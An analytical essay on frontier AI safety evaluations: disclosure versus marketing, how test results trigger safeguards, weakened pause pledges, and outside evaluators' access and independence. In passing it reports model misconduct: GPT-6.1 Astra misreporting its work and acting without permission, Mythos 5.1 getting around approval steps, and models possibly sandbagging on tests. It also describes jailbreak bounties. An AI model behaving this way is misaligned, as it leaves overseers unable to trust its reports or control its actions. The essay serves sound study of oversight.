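The prospectus shows that a commitment to safety can also lose customers. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that the filing warns the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. The filing also discusses customers' objections to how long Fable keeps their data, which Mowshowitz lists among the reasons for Anthropic's rough third quarter. Keeping data helps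 the company detect misuse, but many businesses don't want a supplier to store their conversations.

Anthropic has tried to turn these complaints into selling points. In its September launch post, it advertises a monitoring system, developed with more than 100 customers, that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. It also promises that its cyber safeguards will interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session.

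### The case for publishing

Even if publicity benefits the developer, Christiano's argument for sharing information about capabilities still applies, because hospitals and power companies need warning of a new kind of attack. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on how defenders could prepare for such models and use them. The Decoder reports that AISI expected other models with similar abilities soon and stressed ordinary precautions such as regular patching and strong access controls. If comparable models were coming anyway, keeping quiet about Mythos would have protected people only briefly and left them less time to prepare.

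Anthropic also had to give some explanation for Project Glasswing. It could hardly have asked dozens of companies to urgently search their most important software without telling them why, and the news would probably have spread. If Anthropic had kept the results secret, it alone would have had the model and known what it could do. Marcus's argument for government oversight relied on information that Anthropic had chosen to publish. Outsiders are better off with a self-interested warning they can investigate than with no warning.

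California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also makes some disclosure compulsory. When a large frontier developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, gives the results, and states how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which in principle covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance.

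The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer warn a regulator without making a public announcement. Signing is voluntary, though developers of the most capable models have legal duties under the EU's AI Act either way. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the risks of each such model and how they have dealt with them. They publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks.

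These rules explain why hazard reports exist, but not everything companies do with them. California requires a summary, whereas Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages. The extra detail helps researchers and is far more than a publicity campaign would need. However, neither set of rules requires developers to put their hacking scores on product pages.

### How to tell disclosure from promotion

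A friend told Marcus that it was impossible to separate justified panic from "mere advertising". That may be true of a company's motives, but its publications are easier to judge.

One sign that a company's published test results are more than advertising is that they include results the company would rather not have found. In its September post, for example, Anthropic admitted that Mythos 5.1 can sometimes get around approval steps, and that the company's automated audit gives less visibility into very long tasks and work involving several agents.

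Deciding which results are unfavourable takes some care, though, because a developer benefits from high scores when it sells a model and from low ones when it wants permission to release it. The same post describes Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic has released, but still places it in the lower risk category of the company's compliance framework. Both findings may be correct, but together they are ideal for a seller because they suggest that the model is worth buying and safe enough to sell. Null results deserve similar scrutiny. A report that a model gave novices no significant help is much more useful if it states how many people took part and how large an effect the study could have missed.

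Another useful question is whether anyone else could repeat the test. Outside researchers couldn't repeat the GPT-2 tests because they had neither the full model nor its training code. Most people couldn't use Mythos Preview either, but AISI tested it independently. A developer with good reason to keep the most dangerous tasks secret can still give them to an outside evaluator who is free to publish a disappointing result.

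Anthropic's November table puts Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, next to 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a note underneath, each company's scores come from its own set of tasks, so readers can't tell from them which model is better. A more useful way to judge danger is to compare what attackers can do with a new model to what they can already do with older models, open models and ordinary hacking tools.

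The most convincing evidence would be a commitment, made before testing, that states which results the developer will publish and what it will do at each level of ability, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know the outcome. The developer would then have to publish the dull results along with the alarming ones, and readers could check whether it had followed its plan.

### Why publicity does not cancel a safety cost

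Carmakers advertise good crash-test ratings, but crash tests are still safety work. Similarly, an AI test that leads a developer to restrict a model or helps a hospital fix its software has reduced risk, even if it also brings the company attention. If work that makes a developer look good didn't count as safety work, companies would also have a reason to keep their findings quiet.

Money spent on the publicity itself is a marketing expense, whether it goes to a promotional video about a model's hacking skills or to extra test runs that serve only to fill out a comparison with a rival. Costs are harder to classify when developers also use a benchmark as a development target.

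The credits for Project Glasswing, valued at $100 million, paid for real defensive work and also gave potential customers a free trial, so they were more than advertising. But $100 million is a poor measure of what Anthropic gave up. That figure is based on Anthropic's April prices, and the same number of tokens would cost $32 million at the starting prices for Mythos 5.2. The computing power may have cost Anthropic even less.

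If a company would have paid for a test purely for the publicity, the test isn't evidence that the company sacrificed anything for safety, though it could still protect just as many people.

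## When a test result leads to a safeguard, and what a test is worth when it does not

Under a typical safety framework, the developer compares a worrying test result with a capability threshold and decides whether the model has reached it. If it has, the developer adds the required safeguards, tests whether they work, and holds the model back if they don't. Even an accurate test may do nothing to reduce risk if one of these steps goes wrong.

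### From a result to a decision

In December 2025, nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development, according to METR. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" threshold, and during development for one at the more extreme "Critical" threshold. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the company would withdraw a model from use if it couldn't protect it adequately, or delete the model's weights (the files someone would need to run a stolen copy) if it couldn't keep them secure.

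Most thresholds are descriptions in words, so people can disagree about whether a model has reached one. xAI also set numerical thresholds. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These rules are easy to check, but the second is not very demanding.

Meta's policy was to pause development of a model that seemed to make a catastrophic attack possible, then check whether other obstacles would still stop the attacker. If they would, Meta would add the new scenario to its framework and reassess the model, which might end up in a lower risk category. The policy was sensible if Meta had overlooked a real obstacle, but it also let the company revise its rules after seeing an inconvenient result.

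Executives usually make the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisers. It also describes xAI's thresholds as effectively non-binding, because no procedure connects them to release decisions.

The law leaves developers a lot of discretion too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, but it doesn't set a level of danger at which the developer must stop. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, though each company defines its own risk tiers.

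### Two precautions and a cancelled launch

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), meant mainly to stop the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but its policy required them unless it could show that a model was far enough below the capability threshold.

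The protections included classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls in place. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which would make a model's weights slow to steal because they are so large.

Anthropic had these measures ready because it had started preparing them early. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company expected near-future models to come closer to the threshold. Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4 and to remove or adjust the protections if they proved unnecessary. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, with only the ordinary protections.

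OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI classified as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI classified it as "High" as a precaution, which triggered the safeguards required at that level.

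The tests could have put the model's ability too low or too high. OpenAI tested a version trained not to refuse, but warned that better prompts or longer runs might still draw out more ability. The model could also look up answers online, so a high score might overstate how well it could solve a problem by itself. *Risky Business*, an analysis from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without waiting for proof.

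The third case is from September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes proceeded without asking permission, even using outside tools that might be unsafe. It was worse than its predecessor in both respects, although it was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

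This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a launch. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues had found no such case among the six red-teaming exercises they examined. However, the tests that led to the cancellation were alignment tests, not dangerous capability evaluations. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since few customers want an agent that misreports its work. And cancelling a launch doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the model internally. In July, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model was widely used within the company.

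### Why companies weakened their promises

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep the risks from its models acceptably low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. But it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

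Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Evaluations were also less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was too slow and ambiguous to settle the question. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic also blamed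 a political climate hostile to regulation, and argued that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They also say the pledge gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive safeguard or a pause.

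A strict pledge gives a company a reason to act on a bad result, but also a reason to avoid finding one or to interpret it generously. Without the pledge, the company can more easily be candid, but outsiders have less reason to expect it to act. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and could conclude in one that the industry is imposing a high level of risk while still going ahead itself. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would get the same reaction as a pause. They still came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause very likely and preferred honesty about that.

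The new policy also changed the threshold at which Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The old threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new one is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. A model between these two levels would have required the explanation under the old policy but not under the new one, even with the same test results.

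Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had convincing safety measures, and Anthropic had not yet matched them. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8.

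The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Reviewers complained that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

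Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the seven reviewers share the institute's concerns about AI risk. This is a reason to be cautious about the grades (Anthropic came first with a C+), but the changes to the pledges are public record.

Companies have still held models back since then. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview six weeks after dropping its pledge, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the index came out. A company that weakens its promise may still act on its tests, but outsiders have less to rely on, because a company that held back one model by choice can choose differently next time.

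### What a test is worth to a decision

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the value of a test depends on what the developer does with the result. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause harm of 1,000. A safeguard costs 150 and removes 90% of the harm. The units could be millions of dollars.

Without a test, the developer can release the model as it is, with an expected harm of 10% × 1,000 = 100. Or it can add the safeguard, which costs 150 and leaves an expected harm of 10% × 100 = 10, for a total of 160. The better choice is to release the model without the safeguard.

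Now suppose the developer has a free test that is always right. The developer adds the safeguard only to dangerous models, so one time in ten it pays 150 and the remaining harm is 100. The expected cost falls from 100 to 10% × (150 + 100) = 25, so the test is worth 75.

A more realistic test might catch 60% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. There is a 6% chance that the model is dangerous and the test catches it, which adds 6% × 250 = 15 to the expected cost. There is a 4% chance that the test misses a dangerous model, which adds 4% × 1,000 = 40. The total is 55, so this test is worth 45.

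| What the developer does | Expected safeguard cost | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model without a test or safeguard | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Adds the safeguard without testing | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Acts on a perfect test | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Acts on a test that catches 60% | 9 | 46 | 55 |
| Runs any test, then releases the model unchanged | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Even an accurate test is worth nothing to the release decision if the developer would release the model unchanged whatever the result.

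When a developer would otherwise release the model without a safeguard, and the test never raises a false alarm, the value of the test is:

value = *p* × *d* × (*rH* − *C*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *d* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, *H* is the harm, *r* is the share of that harm that the safeguard removes, and *C* is the safeguard's cost. With the numbers above, this comes to 75*d*. Extra spending on elicitation can reduce risk by raising *d*. False alarms lower the test's value. If the 60% test also flagged a third of the safe models, unnecessary safeguards would cost the developer so much that the test would be worth nothing.

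The example also shows why a developer shouldn't wait for proof. The safeguard costs 150 and prevents harm of 900 if the model is dangerous, so it is worth adding once the chance of danger exceeds 150/900, or about 17%. A result that raises the chance from 10% to 20% is far from proof, but it should still change the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a similar position with Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent, although nobody knows the real probabilities or costs.

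So far the calculation counts harm to anyone as a loss to the developer. A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would have to spend 150 to save 90, so it wouldn't add the safeguard no matter what a perfect test showed. The same test would be worth 75 to society if somebody made the company act on the result, which is a good argument for regulation.

Competition can have a similar effect. If attackers could easily switch to a rival's unprotected model, and the safeguard therefore prevented only 10% of the harm instead of 90%, it would save 100 at a cost of 150, and the developer would be right to leave it out. This is one way to understand Anthropic's argument about collective action. The argument is much weaker when a company is ahead of its rivals, because attackers have no comparable model to switch to, and Anthropic's policy makes an exception for that case.

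### What evaluations cannot show

Nobody knows what share of dangerous models a test would catch. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of a certain type in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

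Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about extreme risks from AI, therefore put little weight on clean results. Such results still provide some evidence. In the example above, a model that passes a test that catches 60% of dangerous models has about a 4.3% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% beforehand. If the test catches only 20%, the chance is still about 8.2%. A manager who believes the first figure when the second is correct will underestimate the danger by almost half.

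Barnett and Thiergart's argument is less convincing for misuse than for some other risks, because evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. Evaluators can have advantages, such as versions of the model that don't refuse requests and permission to fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, but the advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. It also may not be enough against a state with secret expertise.

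A model that might act against its developer's wishes could have abilities that no human tester knows how to draw out, or it could notice the test and deliberately do badly. Researchers can make it seem to the model that it can misbehave unobserved. If it misbehaves, they have learned something important, but if it behaves well, it may simply have recognised the test. Likewise, the kind of tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra can reveal bad behaviour, but a model that passes them may still behave badly elsewhere.

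Tests are even less reliable as forecasts of future models. Many frameworks assume that a model will show weaker warning signs before it becomes dangerous, giving the developer time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model could go from warning sign to danger between two scheduled tests, or that the warning sign and the dangerous ability could appear together. A new scaffold could also improve both at once without further training. If the danger begins while a company is training a model or using it internally, a test just before public release comes too late.

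They recommend setting thresholds well below the level that seems dangerous and stopping development when a model reaches one, at least until the developer can make a better case for safety. They warn that companies will otherwise face pressure to look for quick fixes or argue that the science is too immature to justify a delay.

Anthropic's experience supports part of that warning, since the company cited the immaturity of evaluation science as a reason for changing its policy. But it also shows a problem with the recommendation, which is that a very cautious threshold produces many false alarms, and a company that has to stop each time has even more reason to avoid finding that its model has crossed the threshold. If a threshold is strict, someone outside the company probably needs to decide whether a model has reached it.

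### Reporting results before and after mitigation

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely published results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but not for the finished products, while Google reported results only for the finished version of Gemini 1.5. Meta publicly described its tests for weapons risks from Llama 3.1 in a single vague sentence.

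Different combinations of the two results suggest different responses. If a model is dangerous but its safeguards work, the developer may be able to offer it as an online service, and should concentrate on preventing theft and harmful fine-tuning. If the model is harmless but rarely refuses dangerous requests, it may be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger one. If the model is dangerous and rarely refuses such requests, the developer shouldn't release it at all until the safeguards improve.

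Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related chemistry that are harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe. Another automated system judged whether the models complied.

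| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests far more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 complied at similar rates, but o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. A report would have to cover both ability and compliance to show both differences.

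The conclusions depend on where the thresholds are set. If 60% accuracy is too high, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release. If 80% is acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release, and GPT-4o's weak safeguards are mainly a problem for its successors. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* calls the example's thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary.

The experiment demonstrates the method better than it measures the models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured ability on the finished products. A multiple-choice score is also a poor guide to whether someone could make a weapon. With a sample of only 39 requests, a model that complied with six, or about 15%, could have a true rate of nearly 30%, above the 20% threshold. The difference between GPT-4o and the others is too large to be chance, but the experiment tested compliance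 with ordinary requests and not with jailbreaks, which Bowen and colleagues want companies to test separately.

One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't help make a weapon, it may not matter whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates still help the developer prepare for stronger models. Another objection is that companies may have to build a version without refusals for the test, and that version could be stolen. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage that risk, and propose giving sensitive results to government institutes that would publish a summary. A public report could then state only whether a model had crossed a threshold.

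Testing again after mitigation matters even when everyone agrees that the model is dangerous, because it checks whether the safeguard works. The invented example assumes that the safeguard removes 90% of the harm. If it removed only 10%, its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits on a dangerous model, and the developer would have to find a better safeguard or cancel the release.

### Is measurement alone safety work?

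Some critics would say a test isn't safety work if nobody acts on it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint about two other research methods, interpretability and monitoring a model's written reasoning, writing that "detection is not prevention". The calculation above supports the critics for a single release decision, but a result can also influence later decisions or other people's decisions.

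Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 were useful even though they didn't lead to stronger protections for that model. After the tests, the company expected that future models might need those protections, and it had them ready for Opus 4. OpenAI also kept using the safeguards it introduced for ChatGPT Agent. It gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same precautionary classification, and in 2026 it extended "High" safeguards for biology and cybersecurity to its Instant models for the first time, with GPT-5.5 Instant.

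Regulators and other companies can act on results too. If publishing the result of a perfect test gave a regulator a 20% chance of forcing a reluctant developer to add the safeguard, the test would be worth 20% of 75, or 15. The real chance may be small. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that it mostly didn't. It did find that safety frameworks themselves had influenced laws in California, New York and the EU.

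A test can also show that a safeguard is unnecessary, which saves money and spares customers from pointless refusals. But relying on the test can increase expected harm. Suppose the safeguard in the example cost 50 instead of 150. Without a test, a developer would add it every time, for a total expected cost of 50 + 10 = 60. With the 60% test, the developer would add it only after a bad result. Expected spending on safeguards would fall from 50 to 3, while expected harm would rise from 10 to 46. The total would be 49, so the test would be worth 11 despite the increase in expected harm.

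That can happen even if the developer knows exactly how good the test is. If the developer overestimates the test, it may drop the safeguard when doing so also raises the total cost. With the cheaper safeguard, for example, the total would be 60 if the developer ignored the test and protected every model, but 83 if it relied on a test that caught only 20% of dangerous models.

Anthropic's decision to release Sonnet 4 without the stronger protections may have been a sensible saving or a small risk, depending on how likely its tests were to catch a dangerous model. The more a company relies on clean test results to justify leaving out safeguards, the more effort it should put into measuring how often its tests miss dangerous capabilities.

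## Who does the work: staff, contractors, outside evaluators and volunteers

How much a test misses depends partly on who runs it and how much the developer lets them see. A company's own evaluators have the best access but can publish only what the company approves. Outside evaluators often have more freedom but less access, and their independence depends on who pays them.

### The suppliers

Most contracts for this work are private, so the entries below for vendors and testing firms describe common practice and not any particular agreement.

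| Supplier | Who pays | What the developer gets | What the supplier can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house teams | The developer | Tests, scaffolds, fixes and advice on release | Whatever the company approves |
| Human-data vendors, such as Scale AI and Surge AI | The developer pays the vendor, which pays the workers | Prompts, ratings and attack transcripts, usually to keep | Its own research, but usually nothing about a client's unreleased model |
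| Specialist testing firms, such as Irregular and Gray Swan | Developers, and sometimes governments | Expert attacks, or a platform for running them | Whatever the contract allows |
| Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR and Transluce | Mostly donors | An outside assessment | Their own findings, minus confidential details |
| Government institutes, such as AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | Findings and technical advice | Their own reports, minus sensitive details |
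| Contestants and bounty hunters | Sponsors, for attacks that work | Attacks, and some idea of how hard they were to find | Whatever the rules allow |

In-house evaluators can test unfinished models, read the training data and get help from the engineers who built the models. The company owns everything the evaluators make, including tasks and graders it might later want to use in training.

Scale AI recruits workers through the online platform Outlier, and Surge AI through DataAnnotation. The same person may rate a chatbot's answers one week and try to make it break its rules the next. A vendor that knows where a model fails also knows something about what the developer is working on, so customers care who owns the vendor. After Meta agreed in June 2025 to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using Scale.

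Developers use a fairly small group of organisations for expert testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. OpenAI gave testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. It describes such work as open-ended, with the outside team applying its own methods. It offers assessors payment or free use of its models regardless of what they find, though some decline the money.

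METR is funded mainly by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR still accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, who could stop supplying them at any time. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

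The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is more permissive. It allows the lab to take money from developers if it discloses the amount. In 2025 Transluce received nothing from developers themselves, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026.

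The nonprofits also receive public money. AISI is among METR's donors, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help. Because donors and taxpayers cover METR's salaries, its tests barely add to a developer's safety share.

Contests are cheap for a different reason: they pay only the winners. The prizes in Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition came to less than ten cents an attempt, or under $3 for each policy violation, before the cost of the platform, computing power and judges. An equal split would have given each contestant about $86, but those who won nothing were effectively volunteers.

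Bounties can also require strict secrecy. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to bypass GPT-5's biology safeguards on ten questions with a single jailbreak. Entrants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings.

### Pay and working conditions

The most detailed recent figures cover US data workers in general, not red-teamers. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the Communications Workers of America, its Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Median pay was $15 an hour for a median week of 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Eighty-six percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks.

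The survey comes from groups that campaign for these workers, and its 160 respondents may not be typical of a large and scattered workforce. Still, the information on waiting time is useful, because an hourly rate overstates what people earn if part of the working week is unpaid.

Red-teamers' pay probably varies much more. A virologist or an experienced hacker can charge far more than a general data worker. Even the software developers in METR's study earned at least $50 an hour. At the low end, a vendor may give adversarial prompts to the people who do its ordinary rating work. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of red-teamers' pay.

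In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue that red-teaming has its own psychological risks because it is interactive. Content moderators see abusive material that someone else made, whereas red-teamers have to imagine being the abuser, write the request, and keep pushing until the model produces the material. The paper compares this with the work of actors, therapists and conflict photographers, and proposes adapting the ways those professions cope with similar demands. The analogy is a good reason to take precautions, but research on red-teamers' mental health doesn't show how many of them are harmed.

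*AI Red-Teaming Is a Sociotechnical Problem* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red-teaming to content moderation, which relied on outsourced workers for years before their psychological injuries got much attention. There are signs that the same thing is happening again. In January 2025, TechCrunch reported a lawsuit in which contractors accused Scale AI of making them write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support. Scale responded that it warned workers about sensitive material, let them opt out at any time and offered wellness programmes. These were allegations, but the work they describe is much closer to red-teaming than to ordinary data labelling.

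Jobs at vendors can also disappear quickly. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Scale AI was laying off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and ending its work with 500 contractors. Those figures cover the whole company, so they don't show how many red-teamers lost work. Scale's chief executive said the company had expanded its generative-AI business too fast.

### Evaluators inside the companies

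Outside evaluators have gained a lot of access since 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to influence deployment.

Later evaluators could often publish, but they usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because internal use carries risks and many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that a test of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

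In September 2026, after that incident, the heads of several frontier developers called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. More than 100 people then signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The signatories ask that evaluators have full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings. They also ask that developers neither own the evaluators nor have other significant business with them.

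Anthropic moved first, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six evaluators company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. The company compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require certain redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company has no veto. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

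OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Each has its own terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic's risk assessments | METR publishes; Anthropic can require limited redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
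| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its own report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed | Its own findings, subject to redactions and possible delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training | Some lessons, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

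Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the arrangement in unusual detail. OpenAI pays nothing to Transluce or its staff but covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go as far as the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

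The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and these are the models Apollo worries about most. If Transluce finds a serious problem in one, the committee will know but the public won't, at least until OpenAI releases the model or decides to disclose the problem.

Many safety researchers were disappointed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's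 team, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a process for turning what they learn informally into statements they can publish. Under Apollo's version, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

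This may stop evaluators from publishing office rumors as fact. It also gives OpenAI considerable influence over the evidence that would be hardest to get any other way, such as an engineer's account of a warning that managers ignored. Apollo's right to report a refusal is important because readers would at least know that something was missing.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four good partners for valuable work that nobody forced it to commission, but still fell short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. Even Transluce's limited terms are a big improvement on the secrecy of 2023, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

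### Whether outsiders are independent

An evaluator can refuse payment from a company and still depend on it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations, and people who move between organisations. The head of one member, for example, used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

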